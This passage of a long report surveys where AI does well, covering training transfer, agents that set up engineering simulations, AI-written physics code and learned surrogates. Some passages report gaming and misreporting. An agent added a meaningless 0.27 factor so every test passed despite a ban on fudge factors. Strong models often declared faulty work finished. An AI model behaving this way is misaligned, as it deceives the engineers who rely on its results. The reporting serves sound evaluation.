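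The ratings by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink agree with most of this order. Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average, 56 out of 100, while construction averaged 8. Microbiologists, whom an earlier index rated as highly exposed to language models, scored low, as did chief executives. Power plant operators scored high here and low on the earlier index, because their work involves little text but has clear outcomes and a setting that a computer can simulate. But the ratings are predictions about which tasks AI could learn, and tasks that need a body automatically got zero.

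In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of coding agents to make progress in several scientific fields and gave them no research ideas. In five areas of optimization theory and physical science, the agents produced research notes, paper drafts and some machine-checked proofs. In a sixth area, they proposed laboratory experiments, which remain untested. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the work they had checked, but they estimated that a full review would take them months. Even theoretical work without a machine-checked proof was therefore slower to check than to produce.

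### Cases that do not fit the ranking

AI can be much better at programming in some languages than in others, even when the results are equally easy to check. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave leading models 80 short problems, each with six automatic tests. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five deliberately strange languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, no model solved more than about 11%. The tests were the same, so ease of checking cannot explain the difference.

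Differences in training data and investment can help explain why AI does better in some programming languages than in others. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had about 685,000 projects labelled Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. No company earns money from making AI better at Brainfuck. Brainfuck and Shakespeare are also hard by design, so their rarity may not account for the whole gap.

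When training compares a model's scores across a group of attempts at the same question, the model learns nothing if every attempt fails, because all the scores are equal. Mehta and colleagues calculate that with eight attempts per question and all-or-nothing scoring, 43% of groups teach the model nothing if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and 66% if the chance is 5%. Partial credit helps because some failures come closer to success than others. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the problem is worst when a model has had no exposure to a field. An easy check is therefore of little use until the model sometimes succeeds.

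Three months later, the weakness had partly gone. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models edit files and run their code without limit. GPT-5.4, which had scored at most 11% in the first study even with five rounds of corrections, averaged 99.7% across four of the languages. It often wrote a Python program to generate code in the unfamiliar language. When the researchers banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems it solved fell from 79 to 29.

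Weaker models gained much less from the same freedom, and one averaged only 11%. So a strong model can make up for a lack of training by running a check as it works. That is encouraging for simulation engineering, where offices often have their own file formats and scripts that no model has seen.

How quickly a result can be checked also matters. Tests for software existed when DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, but they took so long to run that the company did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 made large gains in mathematics over the model it started from, but was not much better at software engineering. Later developers did train on such tasks, so this gap came from how long the tests took at the time.

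Language models also became good at conversation, even though it has no correct answer to check against. In R1's final training stage, which added the reward models, its score on a test of everyday requests rose from 62% to 88%, while its AIME score barely changed. Rough scoring can evidently be enough, at least for answers that people can assess by reading them. It would be much less useful for a drag coefficient, because a wrong figure can look reasonable.

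Ease of checking is a good guide to where AI does best, but only among tasks that models sometimes get right and that developers have a reason to train on. Wei's law is too strong if "solvable" includes anything a person could solve. The best candidates for premise 2 are fields with both good checks and plenty of written material, which favours mathematics and mainstream software over most of engineering.

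### How far the skills carry over

If training on mathematics and code made models better at everything, the gaps would start to close by themselves and the uneven period would be short. Cotra and Narayanan treat the question of whether this will happen as a central disagreement about the pace of AI. Narayanan thinks AI will often have to learn on real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time. He accepts that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would count against his view.

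In an early study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not improve elsewhere. To find out why, they trained two versions of one model on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and the other by having it copy worked solutions from a stronger model.

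Both versions improved greatly at mathematics, averaging 54% and 50%, up from 28%. On tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, the version trained by reinforcement rose from 46% to 53%, while the one trained by copying fell to 21%. So the training method can matter more than the subject. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found the same within mathematics, where skills carried over to other tests only when training included the reinforcement stage. However, part of the gain on one test came from learning to give answers in the expected format.

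It also matters which subjects the skills carry over to. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on six kinds of problem, with 3,000 examples of each. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on another subject. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output only when they were trained on that same kind of problem.

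Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning brought out knowledge the models already had from reading a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Transfer was weaker on harder tests, and training only on difficult mathematics lowered one score for simple programming by 9 points. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on mathematics helped every other subject tested, but training on other subjects either had no effect on mathematics or made it worse.

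In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the result that is hardest to reconcile with the checking explanation. They trained a small model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing either the prompts or the kind of reward.

| Training | Contest-style mathematics (MATH500) | AIME | Short programs (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
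| Mathematics, with exact checks | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation, which has no correct answers to check against, improved ordinary mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with exact checks. Training with exact checks helped more on the hardest problems but gave much worse results in conversation. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, scored no better in conversation, at 30.3%.

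These results probably mean that almost any sensible reinforcement helps a small model use what it has partly learned, and that exact checks matter more as problems get harder. The conversation scores may be biased, because a language model judged the answers and may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. But the gap remained on a second conversation test after Yin and colleagues corrected for length and formatting.

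The newest study used a far larger model and longer tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks, and the model improved on all six outside tests. On one test of building complete software systems over several hours, its successes rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20, although none of the training tasks were that long.

In the attempts that Mehta and colleagues compared, the model had mainly learned to finish work properly. It covered the whole specification, kept existing features working, and found its own evidence that a result was correct. An engineer needs the same habits, such as testing a solver on a flow with a known answer before trusting it on a car. However, every test was in computing, and Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data. They cite their own earlier work, in which training on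 office tasks raised a software score from 20.5% to 26.3%, so some habits do seem to transfer between kinds of work.

Given these studies, training on mathematics and code alone is unlikely to even out AI's abilities. The gains spread well to familiar, computer-based work but poorly to unfamiliar or open-ended work, and none of the experiments tested a model's answers against a physical measurement. But developers can train for other skills directly instead of relying on transfer. When Yin and colleagues mixed mathematics and conversation under one reward model, the small model kept its gains in mathematics and reached 54% in conversation. A gap may close within a model generation or two wherever someone can build a decent check or judge.

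The slow fields at the bottom of the ranking could stay behind for longer, though Erdil warns against assuming that future AI will resemble today's. He reproduces a 2016 list of what AI could do, which includes neither programming nor mathematics. More broadly, he argues that the human brain shows what is possible with limited data. A medical researcher learns the job from a few decades of slow and noisy results. If an algorithm could do the same, slow or expensive checks would matter much less.

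## AI agents that set up and run engineering simulations

Setting up a simulation is about as easy to check as writing software, so AI should do well at it. Since 2024, several research groups have built agents that turn a plain-language request into a finished simulation, which provides direct evidence on this part of premise 2.

### From a request to a finished run

Many of these agents work with OpenFOAM, a free and widely used program for simulating fluids. An OpenFOAM simulation, which its users call a case, is a folder of text files. Different files give the starting values and the conditions at the edges, the physical properties of the fluid, and the numerical settings. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case as six or seven files totaling 300 to 600 lines.

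Suppose an engineer asks for a simulation of a column of water collapsing in a tank, and gives the size of the tank and the number of seconds to cover. An agent would go about it roughly like this:

1. Equations: the request involves water, air and a moving surface between them, so the agent picks OpenFOAM's solver for two fluids that do not mix. It looks through the tutorials that come with OpenFOAM for a similar case and reads the files.
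2. Mesh: it writes a file that describes the tank as a block divided into cells, then runs the meshing program.
3. Solver files: it writes the conditions at the walls and the open top, the densities and viscosities, and the time step. A further command fills part of the tank with water.
4. Run: it starts the solver and saves the solver's messages in a log.
5. Repair: if the solver stops with an error, the agent reads the log, changes the file responsible and tries again. Something as small as a missing field or an inconsistent unit can crash the run.
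6. Report: once the log ends normally, the agent extracts the numbers or draws the picture that the engineer wanted.

Early systems divided this work among several "agents", each a language model with its own instructions. *Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with six agents, one each for planning the files, making the mesh, writing the settings, running the solver, diagnosing errors and drawing the results. The system also searches an index of tutorials for relevant passages. Both techniques made sense when language models planned badly and could process little text at once, but newer models might not need them.

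### General agents against specialised ones

*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, September 2026) tested four general coding agents on existing benchmarks, adding nothing specific to simulation except instructions and access to documents. (CAE stands for computer-aided engineering, and a harness is the program around a language model that lets it edit files and run commands.) The largest benchmark was FoamBench, whose main part has 110 OpenFOAM cases. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 solved 96.4% of them, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 92.5%, and agents using DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.5-Plus solved 89.3% and 77.2%. The published figure for Foam-Agent was 88.2%.

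They then varied the conditions for the best of the four agents.

| Condition | FoamBench cases solved, of 110 |
|---|---|
| No tutorials | 89 (80.9%) |
| Tutorials available if the agent wants them | 102 (92.7%) |
| Agent must read the relevant tutorial | 106 (96.4%) |
| The same, plus an instruction to criticise its own files before running | 106 (96.4%) |
| At most 1 OpenFOAM command per case | 1 (0.9%) |
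| At most 2 commands | 79 (71.8%) |
| At most 3 commands | 85 (77.3%) |
| At most 5 commands | 99 (90.0%) |
| At most 10 commands | 106 (96.4%) |

Shi and Zhang conclude that engineers still have to supply only domain knowledge, in the form of tutorials. Repeatedly fixing errors is also decisive, but any modern coding agent already does this.

The 8-point lead over Foam-Agent can't show that the specialised machinery is useless, because Yue and colleagues got Foam-Agent's 88.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model from 2024, and the choice of model makes a large difference. Foam-Agent's success rate fell to 59.1% when they used GPT-4o instead, and the four general agents differed by 19 points even though they all had the same instructions. Testing whether the machinery helps would require running Foam-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6, which Shi and Zhang leave to future work.

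The two figures also seem to use different definitions of success. Yue and colleagues report an "executable success rate", meaning the share of cases that ran. Shi and Zhang counted a FoamBench case as a success only if the computed velocities and pressures also came close to those of a reference run. When Somasekharan and colleagues applied that stricter standard to Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 83.6% of the cases ran but only 33.6% also matched the reference. By that standard, the improvement between the two generations is more like 34% to 96%. That is very fast progress for about a year, though the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a simpler set-up.

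The rise in success from 71.8% to 96.4% overstates the effect of repair. Shi and Zhang treat the 71.8% as success without repair because a typical case needs two commands, one to make the mesh and one to solve. But the collapsing water column needs at least three even if nothing goes wrong, because one has to put the water in the tank. Some of the rise therefore comes from allowing the agent to finish longer cases. Repair still matters, since Foam-Agent's success fell from 88.2% to 56.4% when Yue and colleagues removed the part that reads errors and corrects the files.

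Self-criticism added nothing while repair added a lot, probably because an error log contains information that the agent can't get by rereading its own files. The standard instructions also already made the agent compare its plan with the tutorial item by item and check the files against one another, so the experiment tested only whether a further round of reflection helped.

### What the documents contribute

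Tutorials help agents on FoamBench partly because Somasekharan and colleagues made its 110 cases by changing the boundary conditions and other values in 11 OpenFOAM tutorials. An agent that finds the right tutorial therefore has most of the answer. Shi and Zhang take advantage of this by instructing their agent to copy the tutorial's files and change only what the request names. They also forbid it to refine the mesh on its own judgement, because its results would then no longer line up with the reference. An engineer would normally refine the mesh to see whether the answer changes.

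Still, a lot of simulation work is adapting an old case. A car maker testing its tenth body shape of the year will reuse most of the settings from the ninth. An agent that copies the old settings accurately and changes the right numbers is useful for this work.

FoamBench also has 16 advanced cases that experts in computational fluid dynamics (CFD) wrote without a close tutorial to copy. Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 62.5% of these cases to run and 25% to match the reference. In one case, the request gave the exact positions of two square obstacles in a flow, but the agent still built the wrong shape. Newer models have improved on this. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) reports that on four of the obstacle cases, MiniMax M2.1 kept failing at the geometry and the mesh, while GPT-5.2 made accurate meshes and completed the simulations. Neither model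 received human corrections.

The best evidence that documents matter comes from *PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026), which connected unmodified open models to a database of material properties, known errors and earlier runs, and asked for simulations of heat flow. The tests included three fictional materials whose properties existed only in the database, so the models could not have learned them in training. With the database, the agents scored 1.00 for using the right properties; without it, they made up values and scored 0.34. Even with access to the database, one version of the system failed three of 50 ordinary tasks because it ran out of steps or time. A version that received similar past runs at the start and looked up the rest only when necessary completed all 50.

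Giving an agent documents to read can even replace special training. In work on the NL2FOAM benchmark, a small language model trained on pairs of requests and OpenFOAM files completed all 21 test cases. Shi and Zhang gave four general agents the same training examples to read, and three of them also completed all 21.

So progress in this narrow field has come largely from general language models given domain documents to read. Narrow AI has contributed little to setting up simulations, though learned surrogates are a separate case. Even Foam-Agent was a general model with specialised instructions. This supports premise 2, because a field doesn't have to wait for somebody to build its own AI. It supports premise 4 less, because if simulation engineering improves whenever general models do, other fields with good documents will improve at about the same time, and any one field's lead may be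 short.

Reading engineering drawings is a partial exception. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns a drawing of a structure into a stress calculation. The pipeline scored 0.704 for reading the drawing, compared with 0.639 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model. It also put the information into a valid format 90% of the time, against 42% for Gemini. But the pipeline could check and correct its reading over several rounds, while the general models apparently had only a carefully written prompt. A general coding agent with the same chance to correct itself might close much of the gap.

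Good public documentation is not always enough either. On FEABench, Shi and Zhang asked the agents to solve 15 problems with COMSOL, a commercial program for simulating several kinds of physics together. The problems come from COMSOL's own tutorials, yet the two best general agents solved only 5 of the 15 (33.3%), the same number as the specialised system. On 45 tasks from SimBench, which uses software for simulating moving mechanical systems, compulsory tutorials raised success only from 48.9% to 55.6%. Shi and Zhang think the agents struggled there to model the system, since they mostly knew the commands. These numbers are rough, because each agent ran only once and one more success on FEABench would change its score by almost 7 points, but they are all far below 96%.

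### A finished run and a valid result

A solver can finish normally and still produce a wrong answer, so a benchmark's criteria for success matter. The benchmarks that Shi and Zhang used have very different criteria.

| Benchmark | Cases | What counts as success | Best general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench | 110 | Computed fields come close to those of a reference run | 96.4% |
| FEABench | 15 | The requested number is within 10% of the reference | 33.3% |
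| SimBench | 45 | The code runs, and a language model approves it | 55.6% |
| MetaOpenFOAM, versions 1 and 2 | 8 and 13 | The run completes and settles | 100% |
| NL2FOAM | 21 | The run completes and settles | 100% |
| MCP-SIM | 12 | The run completes and settles | 100% |

The best agents have reached 100% on every benchmark that only requires a simulation to finish running, so scores on those benchmarks no longer separate good agents from better ones. Only FoamBench and FEABench compare the simulation's numerical results with a reference.

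Even FoamBench's accuracy test is fairly lenient. Somasekharan and colleagues pass a case if the squared differences between the agent's values and the reference values add up to no more than 10% of the sum of the squared reference values. Because the errors are squared, the typical error can be as large as √0.1, or about 32%, of the typical value. If the air typically moves at 30 metres per second, errors of 9 metres per second could still pass. An engineer comparing two rear windows may care about a 1% difference in drag. Many of the 106 successful cases may have been far more accurate than the limit requires, but the pass rate alone doesn't show whether they were.

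The reference runs are also simulations, so an agent that matches one has done what a competent user of the same software would do. That is valuable, but it doesn't validate the result, because if the turbulence approximation is wrong for the flow, both simulations will be wrong.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) looked more closely at what agents hand over in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*. They used 30 OpenFOAM tasks with independent reference solutions. The tasks concerned wind around buildings, which planners simulate to judge whether a street will be comfortable to walk along. An agent could earn 60 points for complete and readable files, logs and raw data, and another 40 if a separate program could recalculate the reported figures from the raw data and they agreed with the reference.

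A basic agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash earned at least 60 points on 28 of the 30 tasks, but it got any credit for its numbers on only 6. Some failures were physical mistakes, and others were gaps in record-keeping that made the result impossible to check even if it was right. In one task the agent solved three cases of air flowing over warm ground but left the raw wind speeds for one of them out of its list of evidence, so nobody could recalculate the main figure.

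Qu and colleagues then built a framework that checks the agent's settings and reports against the task while the agent is still working, and sends it back to fix errors. With the same model, the agent earned credit for its numbers on 17 tasks, up from 6, and needed about a fifth fewer steps. In the warm-ground task, a reviewing model detected that the heat flow at the ground did not match the request, and the agent corrected it and reran all three cases.

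Giving the agent a separate workspace and a checklist of the task's requirements in its instructions had made no difference. On the 28 tasks with results for both set-ups, the average score was 62.6 before and 62.3 after. The improvement came once programs and a reviewer checked the actual files. This fits the FoamBench results, where real error messages helped a lot but an instruction to be self-critical didn't help.

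The framework raised scores by an average of 18.5 points on tasks about the wind entering the simulated area, but by only about one point on the hardest part, simulating the flow around buildings. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a cheap model, so a stronger one would probably do better with or without the framework.

Incomplete requests cause another kind of error that a solver won't report. In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked a language model for a simulation of a cube under compression, without giving its size, its material or the load. The model returned a 193-line script for a steel cube with 10-millimetre edges, squeezed by half a millimetre. The script might well run without errors, but its results would be wrong if the client's cube were made of rubber.

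Their own system first asks for the missing information and gets the engineer to approve a plan. After every step it checks that the commands ran, and then that the model has the intended physics, for instance by looking at a picture to see whether the load points the right way. It passed 16 of 18 runs on six test problems in Abaqus, a commercial program for calculating stresses. However, another AI agent played the engineer, so the study can't show how often a real engineer would have to step in, or how long that would take.

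### Work across several programs

Benchmarks built around one solver leave out much of an engineer's work. In the car maker's case, the body shape comes from design software, a second program may generate the mesh, and a third may calculate the flow. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs, covering mechanical design, simulation, manufacturing, buildings, electronics and 3D graphics. A separate program reopens the files the agent produced and checks properties such as dimensions, loads and simulated quantities.

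On a sample of 306 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. Claude Opus 5 also led in simulation, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.5 and two cheaper models about 29. All seven models failed completely on 129 of the tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the scores are probably somewhat out of date.

The models did worse when they had to use menus and a mouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 48.3 on tasks with typed commands, almost matching Claude Opus 5's score, but only 2.0 on tasks with a graphical interface. OpenFOAM, which runs on text files and commands, is therefore the kind of software AI handles best.

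Tasks that required several programs in a fixed order were the hardest, and agents succeeded in 6 of 168 attempts. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale between programs. In another, the agent entered a load as a pressure instead of a force. Four of the tasks also had a free version, in which the agent could install any software and work in any order. Agents succeeded in 13 of 28 attempts at the free versions and in none of the 28 attempts at the fixed ones. The free versions were also easier to pass because the checking program examined only the final design, not the intermediate files. Even so, a company might get more out of agents by changing its procedures to suit them than by making them follow procedures designed for people.

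The strongest models usually failed by declaring faulty work finished (87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Claude Opus 5's). Weaker models more often ran out of steps. An engineer can easily see that an unfinished job needs more work, but an engineering model that looks finished may get through to the next stage with a channel cut into the wrong face. As agents improve, more of their remaining errors may be in work that looks finished, and people will have to check more carefully to find them.

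### Choosing settings without wasting computer time

Skilled engineers also know how fine a mesh needs to be to avoid a wrong answer. Halving the cell size in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and often requires twice as many time steps, so the computer has about 16 times as much work to do. A mesh that is too fine can occupy a cluster for days.

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on thousands of tasks in 11 simulators for fluids, solids and plasmas. In each task, the model had to choose one setting, such as the mesh resolution, that would make the result accurate enough with the least computation. The models succeeded 45–62% of the time on the first guess, or 34–50% when the task required high accuracy. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, they succeeded 66–81% of the time.

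Even when the language models succeeded, their trial and error typically used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as a simple scan, which tries one value after another, from coarse to fine, until the result hardly changes. Cao and colleagues recommend letting the model call a program that does the scan. The models they tested had no such tools and came from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 the strongest. A present-day coding agent could write the scanning program in a few minutes, so the result is more useful as advice on how to use agents than as evidence of what they can't do.

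Cao and colleagues also found that showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet settings from earlier runs improved its first guesses but made it worse at trial and error, because it stayed too close to the examples. Shi and Zhang report a similar failure on their benchmarks, in which agents copied every setting from a tutorial and missed special conditions in the request. Tutorials help agents write the files, but they can make agents less likely to check whether the old settings suit the new problem.

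### Time saved

Hardly any of this research measures how much time engineers save. EngiWorld reports that Claude Opus 5 took about 77 minutes on average for a task in a single program and cost $18.78 per task overall, but it gives no human times for comparison.

In August 2026, researchers who simulate molecules on Frontier, an American supercomputer, estimated that with Claude Code they could prepare the configuration for installing a chemistry program in 10 to 20 minutes, a job that takes an experienced user one or two hours. That is 3 to 12 times as fast, but it excludes the compilation that follows, where the worst errors appeared. They estimated speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude for other difficult technical work, but these larger figures are impressions, because they did not time anyone doing the same work without AI.

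The same researchers found that more output meant more checking. One project with OpenAI's Codex left about 94,000 files, including scripts, inputs and results. Looking at each for ten seconds would take about 260 hours, so someone has to decide which files to trust without looking at them all.

No controlled trial seems to have compared practising simulation engineers doing real jobs with and without an agent. Cao and colleagues list such studies as future work. Given the benchmark results, agents are likely to save a lot of time on routine set-up, particularly for OpenFOAM cases that resemble earlier ones, but it is unknown how much of that saving would remain after engineers check the work. A useful trial would measure the time until a second engineer accepts the result, rather than until the solver finishes, so that it includes the time spent finding errors such as a wrong boundary condition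 or a missing data file.

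## Simulation code written by AI, and learned models that replace solvers

Besides operating existing solvers, AI agents can write new simulation programs. A neural network can also replace a solver by learning to predict its answers.

### Twelve days on a cosmology program

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented case of AI writing simulation code. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, over 12 working days and 57 sessions as it wrote a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The program agreed with an established one, CLASS-PT, to within about 1%.

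CLASS-PT made the work much easier to check. Nguyen had tests written before the code, and each test compared the new program's output with CLASS-PT reference data. The agent began every session with no memory of the last one, so a shared log recorded what earlier sessions had tried and what had failed.

Nguyen recorded 15 problems. The agent resolved ten alone, mostly slips such as storing a matrix in the wrong order or leaving terms out of a formula. Nguyen sped up the fixes for two more by noticing that some numbers were the wrong size. The tests missed the remaining three, which needed a physicist. Nine would be a fairer count than ten, because one item Nguyen's table lists as handled "autonomously" is the introduction of a bad correction factor.

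The longest delay came from the agent's early decision to copy the simpler of two versions of a calculation in CLASS-PT. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint regularity in the spacing of galaxies, and the motion of matter has since blurred it. The simpler version treats this blurring as equal in all directions, but seen from Earth it is stronger along the line of sight than across it. As a result, six of the nine outputs were wrong by between 8% and 86%.

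The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients. Each change that improved one output made another worse, because no set of coefficients could correct that version. Nguyen told the agent its whole design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, but it defended the design and kept adjusting them. It identified the version it needed only after Nguyen mentioned direction-dependent blurring. It then rebuilt that part of the program in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

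Two outputs were still slightly over the 1% limit. The agent multiplied one term of the formula by an adjustable number, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine outputs under the limit, so every test passed. But 0.27 corresponded to nothing in the theory or in CLASS-PT. It was the value that best cancelled the remaining mistake for one set of cosmological parameters at one distance, and the predictions would have been wrong with other parameters. A simulation engineer would be doing the same thing if they multiplied every drag figure by 0.93 because that made one car match its wind tunnel measurement.

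Nguyen had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent treated the number as an ordinary free parameter. Nguyen asked what the number represented, and a test with it set to zero showed that it was masking a deeper fault. The correct fix took three lines of code and needed no adjustable number. The protocol also included tests with other cosmological parameters, but Nguyen reports that they did not catch the problem.

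Nguyen concludes that good supervision mattered more than the model's ability, but the case can't show this because Nguyen never put a stronger and a weaker model under the same supervision. The case is also weak evidence about acceleration, since nobody knows how long Nguyen would have taken alone. It does clearly show how a program can pass its tests for the wrong reason. *spectroxide*, another cosmology program written with Claude, had a similar division of labour. According to *spectroxide* (2026), people chose the physics and supplied results for comparison, while Claude wrote the modules and their tests. Fresh agents also reviewed the work from time to time, which might help with the kind of fixation that took up 33 of Nguyen's sessions.

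### Eight projects where checking became the slow part

A lot of scientific software began as code for a single paper, written by a small team with no time to maintain it. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) collects eight projects, mostly in the life sciences, in which researchers used coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite such programs. Five used OpenAI's Codex alone and three combined it with Claude Code.

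The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that RustQC, which merged 15 quality-control tools for genetic data into one program, cut a run from 15 hours 34 minutes to just under 15 minutes. A new program for generating synthetic genetic data ran about 60 times faster than the old one, partly because it moved the work to graphics processors. But an agent made a program for assembling genomes only about 15% faster. The biggest improvements probably came where the old design wasted the most time.

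The researchers' own work moved from writing code to checking it. In a rewrite of the statistics package bayesm, for instance, the agent inverted a control parameter, using 1/x where it should have used x, and the output looked plausible. The team found a further error in the calculation only by generating thousands of artificial datasets with known answers and checking whether the program's estimates were spread around those answers as they should be. OpenAI also reports that agents produced first versions quickly, while rare cases and small numerical differences took much longer.

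These success stories come from the people involved and were published by a company that sells one of the agents, so they don't show how often such projects fail. One team did report that its first attempt to move an immunology program to a different software library failed in early 2025, before a later attempt succeeded. The developer blames the first failure on the models of the time.

Physics code is a less favourable case for speed. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) tests agents on writing simulations for graphics processors and compares their programs with reference programs. Correct programs from Claude Opus ran at about half the speed of the reference code, and those from GPT at about a third. Agents wrote a program more than 5% faster than the reference on only one task. So an agent may well write a correct solver in an afternoon that takes twice as long to run as the reference code.

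### Reproducing published physics

In Nguyen's project and in most of OpenAI's, an older program could supply the right answers. Agents do much worse when they have to build a simulation from a written description. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could read 30 published physics papers, write the code from scratch and reproduce the numerical results. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% in March 2026, and no agent fully reproduced a single paper.

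The 34% is a weighted sum:

0.05 × 78 (understanding the method) + 0.30 × 43 (correct code) + 0.60 × 21 (accurate data) + 0.05 × 92 (complete files) = 34

So the agent understood most of what it read and submitted nearly everything the task asked for, but its numbers were usually wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex is several releases old, but nobody seems to have published a PRBench score for a newer model. Two later tests are similar.

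| Test | What the agent receives | Best agent | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench, March 2026 | A paper | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 30 tasks |
| PaperBenchX, October 2026 | A paper, a task description and working simulation software | GPT-6 Astra | 13 of 93 tasks (14%) |
| FrontierPhysics, November 2026 | A research goal, with no paper to follow | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 168 attempts (27%) |

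The percentages don't form a trend, because the tasks and standards differ. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to engineering. It uses papers on subjects such as antennas, optical chips and materials, and gives the agents professional solvers. It reruns every submission on a clean machine and gives credit only for results that the rerun produces. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for building the model and 69% for running it, but 53% for validation, which here means analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim.

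Across all ten agent configurations, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both of the early steps, modelling and execution, but only 53 of those counted as full reproductions. Wu and colleagues also found that the average score was 84% in computational materials science but 34% for radio-frequency filters, a neighbouring field, so AI's abilities are jagged even within simulation.

Pure theory seems easier. In one group of 29 reproduction tasks from *PHYRD* (2026), most of them in high-energy physics, GPT-5.6 Sol got every part right on 18. Rerunning a paper's released code is easier still. *CORE-Bench Hard* tests this, and its creators have declared the benchmark solved. Agents struggle mostly when they have to turn a prose description of a physical system into numbers.

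*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is harder in one way, because the agent must find its own method. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 projects. Each agent got a brief like one a professor might give a student, and had up to ten hours to produce data and a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 46% of attempts, and in 27% it also met every requirement the physicists considered essential.

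That is impressive, given that the physicists reported spending more than 8,000 hours on the original research, or at least 140 hours per project. Progress is also fast. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7% of attempts, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed 23%. But the test has an answer key, and without one, a team on a new project would have to work out for itself which quarter of the papers to trust.

The agents' own checks would not help much with that. Physicists who read through GPT-6 Astra's failures blamed a lack of rigorous reasoning in 48% of them and poor physical intuition in 34%. Gaps in physics knowledge were less common. A typical mistake was circular checking, in which the agent validated its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Nguyen's agent, which used older models, had the same weakness half a year earlier, so better models have not yet removed it.

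### How a learned surrogate works

A learned surrogate avoids the equations altogether. To build one for car bodies, an engineer runs the solver on, say, 1,000 shapes and records the drag coefficient for each. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers θ to make the average squared error as small as possible:

error = (1/N) × Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the description of shape i, yᵢ is the solver's answer, f is the network's prediction, and N is the number of shapes. The engineer leaves some shapes out of training and uses them to measure how well the network predicts the solver's answers for new cars.

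A surrogate is fast because it skips the solver's repeated corrections in tens of millions of cells. The trained network does one fixed series of multiplications and additions, which may take a second. But training it also takes computing. If training needs 1,000 solver runs and as much computing as another 100, the surrogate saves computing only when designers want more than about 1,100 predictions. A company that checks ten shapes a year is better off running the solver, but a surrogate is practically necessary if a program has to search through a million shapes.

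This training doesn't force the network to obey the laws of motion. It learns one of many patterns that fit the examples but give different results in other cases. A surrogate trained only on saloon cars may return a plausible but badly wrong drag figure for a pickup truck, because its training data included no examples of air tumbling into an open cargo bed. The solver would at least apply the right equations to the new shape.

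A surrogate trained on solver runs also inherits the solver's mistakes. Its distance from reality can be as large as the two errors added together:

|surrogate − reality| ≤ |surrogate − solver| + |solver − reality|

More solver runs shrink only the first term. To reduce the second, the company needs measurements of real cars.

### Weather forecasting

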